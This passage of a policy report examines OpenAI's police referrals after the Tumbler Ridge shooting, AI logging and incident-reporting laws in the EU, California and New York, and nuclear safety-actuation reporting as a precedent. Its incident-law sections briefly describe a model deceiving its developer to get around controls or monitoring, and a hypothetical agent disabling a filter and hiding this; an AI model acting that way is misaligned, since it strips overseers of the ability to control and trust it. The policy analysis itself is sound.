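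At the time of that meeting, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint. On 30 October 2026 the company announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. The first figure comes from unnamed people and the second from the company, so they may not cover the same kinds of referral, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain all of an increase this large.

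Two hundred referrals a quarter is still only about two a day, or about one per quarter for every 4 million weekly users ChatGPT had in autumn 2025.

According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI's announcement didn't name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or say how many referrals concerned a specific person or led to arrests or charges. It also gave no error rate and no count of the flags that staff reviewed. Two hundred referrals would be about one in five if reviewers examined 1,000 serious cases that quarter, but one in 500 if they examined 100,000. The lower rate would suggest a much stricter threshold or a much noisier queue.

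OpenAI already publishes figures on some of its other dealings with authorities. *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026 and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material, which fall under separate rules.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new edition every six months. The report will describe how the company detects, investigates and responds to cases involving violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or error rates.

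Readers would need the number of cases at each step from flag to referral, and what the police found, to judge the threshold. The absence of an attack is weak evidence that a referral worked, because most of the people referred might never have attacked anyone. Finding a weapon or a written plan would be stronger evidence. OpenAI could also check a sample of the cases it investigated but did not refer.

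### The Brazilian and Florida cases

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whose case the BBC covered in detail in a report published in Turkish as *ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı*. OpenAI passed his messages to the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested him on 19 June 2026, three days after receiving the file.

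The police allege that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son by 20 June, attack other people and then take his own life. He denies wanting to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. After delays in the investigation, he was released on 13 August, having spent 54 days in custody. As of the September report, prosecutors had not charged him, but he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy and his mother.

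A senior officer told the BBC that the police had confirmed everything the company sent them. In the man's home they found a knotted rope and four bottles of unidentified substances, which officials thought might point to suicide. But investigators were still examining his phone to learn whether he had really approached a hitman, as he had claimed in the chats. This matters because under Brazilian law, planning a crime is not normally illegal until a person begins to carry it out.

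OpenAI also gave the police only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies, and declined to explain why. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that a court would need the entire exchange to see whether the chatbot merely reacted to the man or helped to shape what he wrote. The company's choice of what to share may therefore affect the fairness of a trial as well as the speed of an investigation.

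Less is public about the Florida case. The BBC cites US media reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI in August to a 25-year-old man who had allegedly shared plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. The second report OpenAI linked to is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The two may be the same case, but neither Rijo nor the BBC confirms that.

In both the Brazilian case and the Florida case described by the BBC, the alleged target was a specific person. According to the police, the Brazilian messages also included a date and possible means, so the user might have been referred under the old test. These cases are reasonable evidence that a referral can reach the police quickly, even across borders. They offer little support for the looser criteria, which matter most when a user leaves out the target, the means or the time.

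### Why some people want more referrals

Supporters of a lower threshold can argue that the police know things a company doesn't. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege that officers had previously dealt with the shooter and removed firearms from her home, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting*. OpenAI's reviewers saw several days of violent writing but had no obvious way of learning about any earlier police contact. An officer with both pieces of information might have rated the danger much higher than either the company or the police could alone. But the police, who already knew her, might have done nothing new.

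Closing an account does little to stop a person who is planning violence. The shooter opened another one, and a user could also switch to a different company's chatbot. A ban also prevents the company from seeing later messages that might have shown the plan becoming more definite. The argument for reporting is that if a case is serious enough for a dozen employees to debate, the company should tell someone with the power to visit the person.

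After the attack, Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI to do more and asked for a direct line between the company and Canadian police, which OpenAI promised. Members of OpenAI's investigations team had argued the previous summer for far more referrals. Their view deserves weight because they had read the cases, but people whose job is to find dangerous users may also tend to overestimate how many there are.

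Victims' families claim in their lawsuits that OpenAI's leaders kept quiet because a report to the police would have exposed the volume of violent conversations on ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). No court has ruled on that claim. But a company has an interest in making its product look safe, which is a good reason not to let its managers alone set the threshold for reporting users.

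### The privacy case against a low threshold

OpenAI's legal team argued at the 2025 meeting that users should have more privacy, a view Altman had reportedly expressed too. The company also warned that excessive enforcement causes harm, such as when police turn up unannounced and distress a young person and their family.

How often that would happen depends on how well reviewers can judge intent. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, doubts that current technology can reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from a person planning a real one. He thinks a credible threat shows up only in patterns of behaviour across several sessions, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. OpenAI's reviewers can look at such patterns, but only within accounts they know belong to the same person.

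To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 1,000 accounts reach the deeper investigation in one quarter, and 20 of them belong to people who would attack someone if nobody stepped in.

| | Strict test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred | 10 | 200 |
| Referred users who would attack | 5 | 15 |
| Referred users who would not | 5 | 185 |
| Attackers not referred | 15 | 5 |

The looser test finds ten more attackers but also sends the police to 180 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 18 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that if each mistake meant a short, polite conversation at the door. It looks much worse if a mistake can mean armed officers, or 54 days in custody for a man who never took a step towards a crime, as may turn out to have happened in Brazil. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the police respond, which varies by country and which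 the company doesn't control.

Mistaken referrals may also affect minority groups more. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that biased monitoring tools could flag their members more often. She adds that therapists, who can have a legal duty to warn, are licensed and trained to assess threats, while AI companies are neither.

A larger group of people who use chatbots for mental health support might keep their worst thoughts to themselves for fear of being reported. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them stayed silent, that would be 12,000 people, far more than the number of referrals. OpenAI's police threshold concerns harm to others, not suicide, but a frightened user may not know that. This effect is predicted, not measured, and how much it matters depends on how much those conversations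 help.

Some proposals would give companies options besides staying silent or calling the police. An independent body could set reporting protocols and assess threats, learning the user's identity only after deciding that the danger is real. Companies could also tell users plainly when they share users' conversations. For teenagers with linked accounts, OpenAI already notifies parents of violations involving violent threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A parent can lock away a gun faster than an officer can get a warrant, but notifying the parent doesn't help if the parent is the intended victim.

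### Lawsuits and bills since the attack

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court on 21 September 2026. It is the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, according to Parminder Kumar Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The province wants to recover costs such as policing, trauma care and a replacement school. Its first claim is that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. It bases this claim on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened someone. No court has yet applied that duty to an AI company. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told TechCentral.ie that under current law a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" that a therapist has with a patient.

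The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. If that claim succeeded, a company could face more liability for describing its referral policy than for keeping silent. The lawsuits also give companies a reason to report more, because a missed attack can lead to dozens of claims, while a person the police visit by mistake may never find out which company reported them.

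On 14 October, eight US states sued OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance law, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Florida had filed a similar case in June. The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and assists with plans for violence, so their case is mainly about what the chatbot writes rather than whom OpenAI notifies about a user. No court has found these allegations to be true.

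In Canada, Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. A safety advocate quoted in paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) thinks the bill's effect will depend on details still to be settled. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. Dehaas objects in *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech* that heavy fines would lead companies to remove all borderline content. Companies that feared fines for missing threats could likewise report every borderline user to the police.

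A separate Canadian bill covers information that police demand rather than information that companies volunteer. It would require electronic service providers to keep more metadata about their customers and would lower the threshold for police access, in some cases without a warrant, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). The House of Commons has passed the bill, and on 25 November the Senate proposed amendments intended to protect companies' defences against cyberattacks.

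## What must AI companies log and report by law?

OpenAI largely sets its own threshold for contacting the police. AI laws impose three other kinds of duty: keeping logs, submitting counts and reporting individual incidents. The most relevant laws come from the EU, California and New York. None of them requires a company to report every refusal or filter activation, and most of their incident rules apply only after serious harm.

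### Logs under the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications, scoring credit, grading students and prioritizing emergency calls, but not general chatbots. The study assistant that explained how malware spreads would therefore probably not be covered, but a version that marked students' coursework probably would be.

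Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these records should help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or change substantially, help its provider monitor it after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

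Article 12 doesn't mention refusals or filters, so an activation counts as an event only if it is relevant to one of the three purposes. Many activations in a high-risk system would be. Suppose a recruitment tool's filter blocks a CV because the applicant has done research on explosives. The block changes how the tool treats that person, and the provider would need to know about it to judge the tool's performance. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, reads Article 12 as covering logs that identify inputs which cause unwanted behaviour. On that reading, the log should include wrongful blocks, which a provider can hardly capture without recording the other blocks too. The provider would have a better case for leaving out an activation irrelevant to risk or performance, such as the tool's refusal to write a poem.

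Outside biometrics, Article 12 also doesn't specify whether the log must contain the text of the exchange. A record with a time, a category and a score might satisfy it.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A provider is usually the company that sells the product under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. If the study assistant marked coursework, the small software firm would be the provider and a school would be the deployer. The AI company that rents out the model would hold the fullest record of its filters' scores, but the software firm wouldn't control those logs and could keep only the fields the API returns, unless its contract gave it more.

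Under Article 21, an authority can get access to a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, but regulators don't receive these logs routinely. A company may therefore have to record activations that no reviewer or regulator looks at.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs are inadequate for high-risk work that people and AI systems share. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion about roles or weak oversight. For a safety filter, this suggests recording both the alert and what the reviewer decided about it. A log of the filter's scores alone would not show whether a reviewer wrongly dismissed the alert or nobody opened it.

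### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The logging duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a 16-month delay, to 2 December 2027, for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the delay is 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

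A system already on the market before the new date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in 2026 could run for years without any logging duty under the Act, as long as its provider does not significantly change its design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

Engineers also lack a finished standard for what to log. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities for AI systems and a shared record structure. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment as part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the international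 standard as a final draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives June 2027 as the European edition's publication date, which would leave companies less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

Under the European draft, companies would use their own risk management to decide which events to log, according to VDE, a German engineering association. Two companies with similar products could therefore keep very different logs. If a company relies on an output filter to control a serious risk, its risk assessment should require logging every activation of that filter. A company that controls the same risk by giving its system no access to the subject may have hardly any activations to log.

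### California's count of crisis notices

California's SB 243 is one of the few laws that require companies to count how often a safety layer activates. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, some video-game characters and some voice assistants. The law may well cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, since many people talk to it about their lives and it isn't clearly within any of these exclusions.

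California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must include "the number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the preceding calendar year. Operators must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and how they stop the chatbot from discussing suicide with users in harmful ways. The Office must post data from the reports on its website.

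A report filed in 2027 would cover notices from 2026, so an operator should already have been counting them. The operator needs only a running total and doesn't have to keep conversations. SB 243 forbids identifiers or personal information in the report. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described the same count in its April 2026 summary of the law, while it was considering another bill on companion chatbots.

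The published numbers will be as hard to interpret as other activation counts. A total of 100,000 notices could involve 100,000 people or 10,000, and a more sensitive filter would raise the total even if users were no more distressed. A chatbot that missed most suicidal users could look safer than a competitor that caught them, because it would send fewer notices.

SB 243 doesn't require operators to report their total number of users or conversations, so readers can't turn the count into a rate. Operators must use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. This may rule out very crude filters, but two operators could still comply with different thresholds.

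According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. It would also have required regular independent audits. The count of the chatbot's remarks would have measured how often the product behaved badly. A regulator would probably learn more from that than from a count of notices, which mainly measures how often the safety layer acted, although an operator can't count remarks it fails to detect.

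SB 243 also requires much less reporting than the EU does for its database of individual content-moderation decisions on online platforms. The Office of Suicide Prevention will receive one total per operator each year, which its staff can read in minutes.

### Reports on single incidents

The EU has separate incident rules for AI models and for high-risk systems. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

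Article 73 sets fixed reporting deadlines for high-risk systems. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a provider can argue that it has no such system to report on before December 2027.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

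- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) helps companies show that they comply with Article 55. It sets reporting deadlines in days where the article says only "without undue delay", and it adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents to be reported, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

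Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report four types of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and the second is loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

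New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, its definition of an incident closely follows California's, but the Act gives companies much less time to report one.

| Rule | Deadline for a report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems |
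| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

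Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. The table shows the maximum time allowed, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

The deadlines therefore depend on what people have read. A company may have logged a dangerous conversation in March and opened the record only in June, after someone was hurt. Article 73 doesn't define awareness, and an unread log entry is weak evidence that the company knew. A company that reviews few alerts could become aware of incidents later than one that reviews many, and so get more time to report them. A regulator could reduce this advantage by also asking when the first relevant record entered the log.

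### Three cases under the incident laws

Suppose a user asks an AI model for help making a nerve agent. In the first case, the model correctly refuses and the user leaves. In the second, an input filter misses the request and the model starts to answer, but an output filter blocks the text. In the third, the input filter misses the request, the output filter misses the answer, and the user receives working instructions.

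| Case | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal | No report | No report |
| One filter fails, another blocks the answer | No serious incident; a report is possible if a high-risk system presents a continuing risk | No report, unless the model deceived its developer to get around the controls |
| Harmful answer, but nobody uses it | Usually no report | Usually no report |
| Harmful answer contributes to one death | Report, if the rules cover the model or system | Usually no report |
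| Harmful answer contributes to a chemical attack that kills 60 people | Report, if the rules cover the model or system | Report |

A correct refusal isn't an incident under any of these laws, because the safety layer worked and nobody was harmed, but a wrongful refusal can be. For example, a filter in a system for sorting emergency calls might mistake a caller's description of an overdose for a request about drugs and block it. If the patient died as a result, the provider would have to report the malfunction under Article 73 within ten days. If a system for assessing benefit claims refused some applicants in a way that broke anti-discrimination law, that could be a serious incident even if nobody was injured, because the EU definition includes breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

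EU law may therefore require companies to report some false positives but not correct refusals. A company that logs only dangerous requests could miss the refusals the law requires it to report.

The second case is a near miss. The EU definition of a serious incident excludes it, however dangerous the blocked text was, because the failure led to no harm. But other duties in the AI Act can apply even if no one was hurt. Under Article 20, a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26 and must also stop using the system.

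These duties depend more on the system's overall condition than on any one event. A filter that missed one request in a million would probably not trigger them, but a filter that had been switched off for a week might. Like the logging duties, they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They also cover only high-risk systems, so if the nerve-agent request went to an ordinary chatbot, the provider wouldn't have to report the near miss under Article 20.

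California and New York cover a near miss only if it involves deception by the model. If an agent disabled the first filter and hid this from its developer, the event could be reportable even though the second filter stopped the answer. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so unless the damage was enormous, it would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it met the deception test. That would depend on what the agents concealed from OpenAI and how much this increased the risk of a catastrophe.

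New York nearly adopted a broader reporting rule than California's. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to report a "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A filter failure could have met that test before anyone was hurt. The amended law instead followed California's narrower list of incidents.

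Near misses also get little attention elsewhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed public evidence from 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Whether the company must report the third case depends on what the user does next. If the user never reads the instructions, the failure is still serious, but the company probably has no duty to report it. A single death could be reportable in the EU. In California, it would normally fall far below the 50-person threshold for catastrophic risk, and answering a user's question isn't the same as losing control of the model.

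The Tumbler Ridge attack would probably not have met California's test either, because the known casualties were well below 50, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed. In the EU, a similar attack could be reportable regardless of the number of victims if the chatbot's answers had directly or indirectly led to the deaths. A company could flag the user, read the conversations and close the account, and still reasonably conclude that the chatbot hadn't caused the attack. The incident laws deal with harm from AI systems, so they are a poor substitute for a rule on when to warn the police about a user.

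### Privacy law and retention limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits logging by requiring companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. A conversation about suicide reveals information about a person's health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data. Replacing a username with a hash lowers the privacy risk, but the record is still personal data if the company can link it back to the user.

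The AI Act doesn't override these limits. Its six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, and Articles 19 and 26 specifically mention data-protection law as a possible exception. A company can reduce the conflict by deleting different parts of a record at different times. It might delete the text of most false positives after 30 days, keep the category, score and filter version for six months, and store monthly totals indefinitely. If the totals contained no information about identifiable people, the GDPR would not limit how long the company kept them.

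Under this approach, records may be deleted before evidence of harm arrives. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account about eight months before the attack. By the time of the attack, a 30-day limit on stored text and a six-month limit on the log would both have expired. A company therefore has a good reason to keep records of serious, reviewed cases longer than those of routine refusals, even though both may begin with the same kind of filter activation.

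Companies keep safety records for different lengths of time. In 2025, OpenAI's standard policy for its API was to delete abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days, unless the law required it to keep them longer. Anthropic's policy for its consumer products allowed it to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. An auditor could therefore find a score but be unable to check whether it was correct, because Anthropic had deleted the text years earlier.

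OpenAI's no-retention contracts with some customers make incidents harder to investigate. If one of these customers' users received a harmful answer, OpenAI might know that a filter had activated but have no text to examine, though the customer might have kept a copy. OpenAI could still report a count like the one in SB 243, which needs no text, but a useful incident report usually requires someone to reconstruct what happened.

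Courts can also force a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs as evidence in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order applied even to chats users had deleted. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with no-retention contracts. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already stored.

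The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Most of the people in the sample presumably had nothing to do with the copyright dispute. A court could also order a company to hand over a log of safety activations, which would contain many more conversations about suicide, violence and crime than an ordinary sample. Promising to use the log only for safety wouldn't prevent this, but deleting the text of routine false positives on a fixed schedule would leave less to hand over.

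## Why do nuclear plants report safety-system actuations?

AI incident laws generally apply only after serious harm. US nuclear plants must also report many events in which a safety system worked as intended and nobody was hurt. An actuation occurs when such a system operates, for example when a reactor shuts down automatically because its water level has fallen too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, wants to know about actuations because they usually mean something else in the plant went wrong first. These rules are the closest industrial precedent for reporting cases in which an AI safety layer activated and worked.

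### Which actuations plants must report

Federal regulations require nuclear plants to phone the NRC's operations centre promptly after a safety-system actuation (10 CFR 50.72) and to submit a fuller report later (10 CFR 50.73).

The deadline for the call depends on the event. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, plants have four hours to report an actuation of the reactor protection system, which shuts down the reactor, or a discharge of emergency cooling water. They have eight hours to report actuations of most other listed safety systems. Declared emergencies fall under separate rules.

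The plant must submit a written report on Form NRC 366 within 60 days of discovering the event. Under eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the report must describe what happened, the cause of each failure if known, how the safety systems responded and how the plant will prevent a repeat. An expert who doesn't know the plant should be able to follow the account. The plant must report the event however minor the part that started it, even if a cheap sensor caused a shutdown.

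The rule keeps the number of reports down by covering only nine groups of systems, including emergency cooling, backup diesel generators and the valves that seal off the containment building. It also exempts actuations that are part of a planned test or a planned step in running the reactor.

The third limit concerns invalid actuations. An actuation is valid if it responds to a real plant condition, such as low water in a steam generator, or if an operator starts the system on purpose. Any other actuation, such as one caused by a faulty sensor, is invalid. A plant doesn't have to report an invalid actuation if the system was properly out of service or had already done its job. It can report most others by phone within 60 days instead of in writing.

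| Event | Quick phone call | Report within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Low water shuts down a running reactor | 4 hours | Written |
| A faulty signal shuts down a running reactor | 4 hours | Written |
| A diesel generator starts because outside power has failed | 8 hours | Written |
| A faulty signal starts a diesel generator that is in service | None | Written or by phone |
| A diesel generator starts during a planned test | None | None |

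The second row shows that plants must report their most disruptive false alarms as fully as real ones. A false alarm that shuts down a running reactor is an unplanned disturbance even if nothing was wrong with the plant beforehand.

Plants must also report some failures that no safety system responded to, such as a condition that could have prevented the plant from shutting down the reactor or removing its heat. The rule for such conditions doesn't require a plant to report a single broken component if a working backup in the same system could have done the job. But a plant must report a single cause that disables two independent sets of equipment in one system. The AI equivalent would be a software update that switched off both the input and output filters, even if nobody sent a dangerous request that day.

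### A storm at Pilgrim

In January 2015, a winter storm cut outside power to the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts, and the reactor shut down. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) describes what followed.

The plant notified the NRC's operations centre, where staff are on duty around the clock. An officer there records each call and enters the event in a database, which feeds a regular morning email to NRC staff. If the event looks complicated, the officer also phones the people concerned, typically within an hour. The NRC usually posts the notification on its public website by the next business day.

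About ten hours after its first notification, Pilgrim made a second. The plant had not responded to the shutdown as it should have, and some of the systems meant to limit the consequences had failed. The NRC's incident response centre began monitoring the plant, even though the event had not met the criteria for activating the emergency plan. A rule that covered only injuries and declared emergencies would not have required either notification.

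The plant then had until late March to submit its written report. The report had to explain the failures as far as the plant could and state which other equipment could have done the same job. The two calls let the NRC respond while the event was still unfolding, and the 60 days allowed for the written report gave the plant time to investigate why it happened.

In the same year, both reactors at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland shut down at the same time. Within about 24 hours, the NRC evaluated the event and decided to send inspectors.

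### How many reports there are, and what they are for

There are few enough calls for people to read every one. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* summarises a 2026 notice in which the NRC estimated that it would receive 563 responses a year on its worksheets for phone notifications. These would take 281.5 hours in total, or half an hour each. If they all came from the roughly 95 US power reactors, that would be about six a year per reactor. The figure per reactor would be lower because the estimate also covers fuel facilities, research reactors and users of radioactive materials. But the worksheets are optional, so the estimate may leave out some calls.

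Only some of these calls concern actuations. Even if every power reactor had one unplanned shutdown a year, which is probably an overestimate, the country would have about 95 shutdowns a year.

Few reports lead to a special visit. From 2006 to 2018, the NRC carried out 140 reactive inspections, which are plant visits prompted by a particular event. The yearly average fell from about 14 in the first seven years to about seven in the last six. The industry has claimed that the NRC sends teams to only 1% of non-emergency events, but the NRC points out that this figure leaves out the evaluations it does before deciding whether to send a team. The NRC also sometimes sends extra inspectors as part of its routine programme.

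The NRC also uses the combined reports to estimate how reliable different types of equipment are, which requires plants to report the same kinds of event consistently. For this reason, it requires a written report when an emergency service water system starts. It doesn't require a quick call, because the start alone doesn't indicate what sort of disturbance the plant is having.

Another use is the study of accident precursors, events that could have led to a severe accident if more equipment had failed. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each event came. Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two diesel generators is under repair. If the other generator fails to start 2% of the time, and staff can't restore power in time in 5% of those cases, the chance of damage to the reactor core is 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. With both generators available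 and failing independently, it would be one in 50,000. (These figures are invented.)

A reactor can shut down safely whether or not its other safety equipment was available, so a simple count of shutdowns wouldn't distinguish the two cases. An analyst can tell them apart because the written report must include which other equipment was available. A count of blocked AI requests has the same weakness, since it doesn't show whether another safeguard would have stopped the answer if the first had failed.

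### How the list replaced a label

The reporting requirements have changed several times. A 1980 rule, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island, required plants to report 12 types of significant event within one hour. Later amendments removed several categories and gave plants longer to report many of the others.

In October 2000, the NRC amended its rules to cut reports of events with little or no safety significance. Until then, plants had to report actuations of "any engineered safety feature", a term each plant defined differently in its own safety documents. Several plants left out their emergency diesel generators, which are very important for preventing an accident, while most included less important systems, such as fuel building ventilation.

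The NRC replaced the label with a fixed list of systems. Most of the 27 comment letters came from companies that ran nuclear plants, and most commenters objected to the list. They argued that a system's importance varies between plants and that each plant's own documents already identified the right equipment. The NRC agreed that importance varies, but replied that the systems on its list are almost always important. Auxiliary feedwater pumps, for example, supply water to the steam generators when the usual supply fails. However a plant's documents classify these pumps, if they start on a valid signal, something abnormal has happened in the plant.

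The companies did persuade the NRC to change parts of the list. A water-cleaning system routinely shut itself off as staff returned it to service after maintenance, and the NRC also stopped requiring reports of those shutoffs. It expected fewer reports overall, although some plants would have to report more.

An AI rule that covered "all safety filters" could have the old problem. One company might call a classifier a safety filter while another called a nearly identical one a quality check, and only the first company would have to report activations.

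### The industry's petition against quick calls

In August 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to stop requiring immediate notification of non-emergency events. Plants would still have to submit the written reports.

The institute argued that the calls duplicated conversations with resident inspectors, the NRC staff based at the plants, and distracted plant staff while they were handling an event. In its view, the NRC had never needed to act within hours to protect the public from one of these events, and a report within 60 days was soon enough for everyone else.

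The NRC rejected most of this. Plants tell resident inspectors about events voluntarily, so if a reactor shut down on a Friday night, the inspector might not find out until Monday. The operations centre also records its calls, but nobody would record a conversation with an inspector. Pilgrim and Calvert Cliffs are good evidence that quick notice can matter, but two cases don't show that every type of event on the list needs a call.

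Of the 16 public comments, 11 came from the institute or plant operators, and all 11 were in support. Several operators said the calls contained too little information for other plants to act on, and that they learned more from the written reports. But a nongovernmental organisation wanted to keep several kinds of notice, including those for actuations, because the seriousness of an event may not be obvious at first. Pilgrim fits that argument, since the complications led to a second notification ten hours later.

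Much of the work for plants is deciding whether to report an event. One commenter estimated that each licensee evaluates 30 to 40 events a year that turn out not to be reportable. Another complained that words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could" lead to strenuous debates within companies and with the NRC. Plants sometimes report an event to meet the deadline, then retract the report.

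Clearer guidance can reduce this work. Plants used to make hundreds of reports a year about major losses of emergency-response capability, such as being unable to communicate with the outside. After the NRC endorsed an industry guide that defined these losses more precisely, the number fell to about 50 or 60. A vague definition can therefore add many reports to the total, although some of the reports that plants stopped making may have been important.

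### From the 2021 decision to the 2026 proposal

In 2020, NRC staff warned that dropping some of the notices could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events. In July 2021, the Commission told the staff to start work on a new rule anyway. The staff could not shift information-gathering work from plants to resident inspectors, and they had to stop if the costs outweighed the benefits or if the agency's awareness would decline too much.

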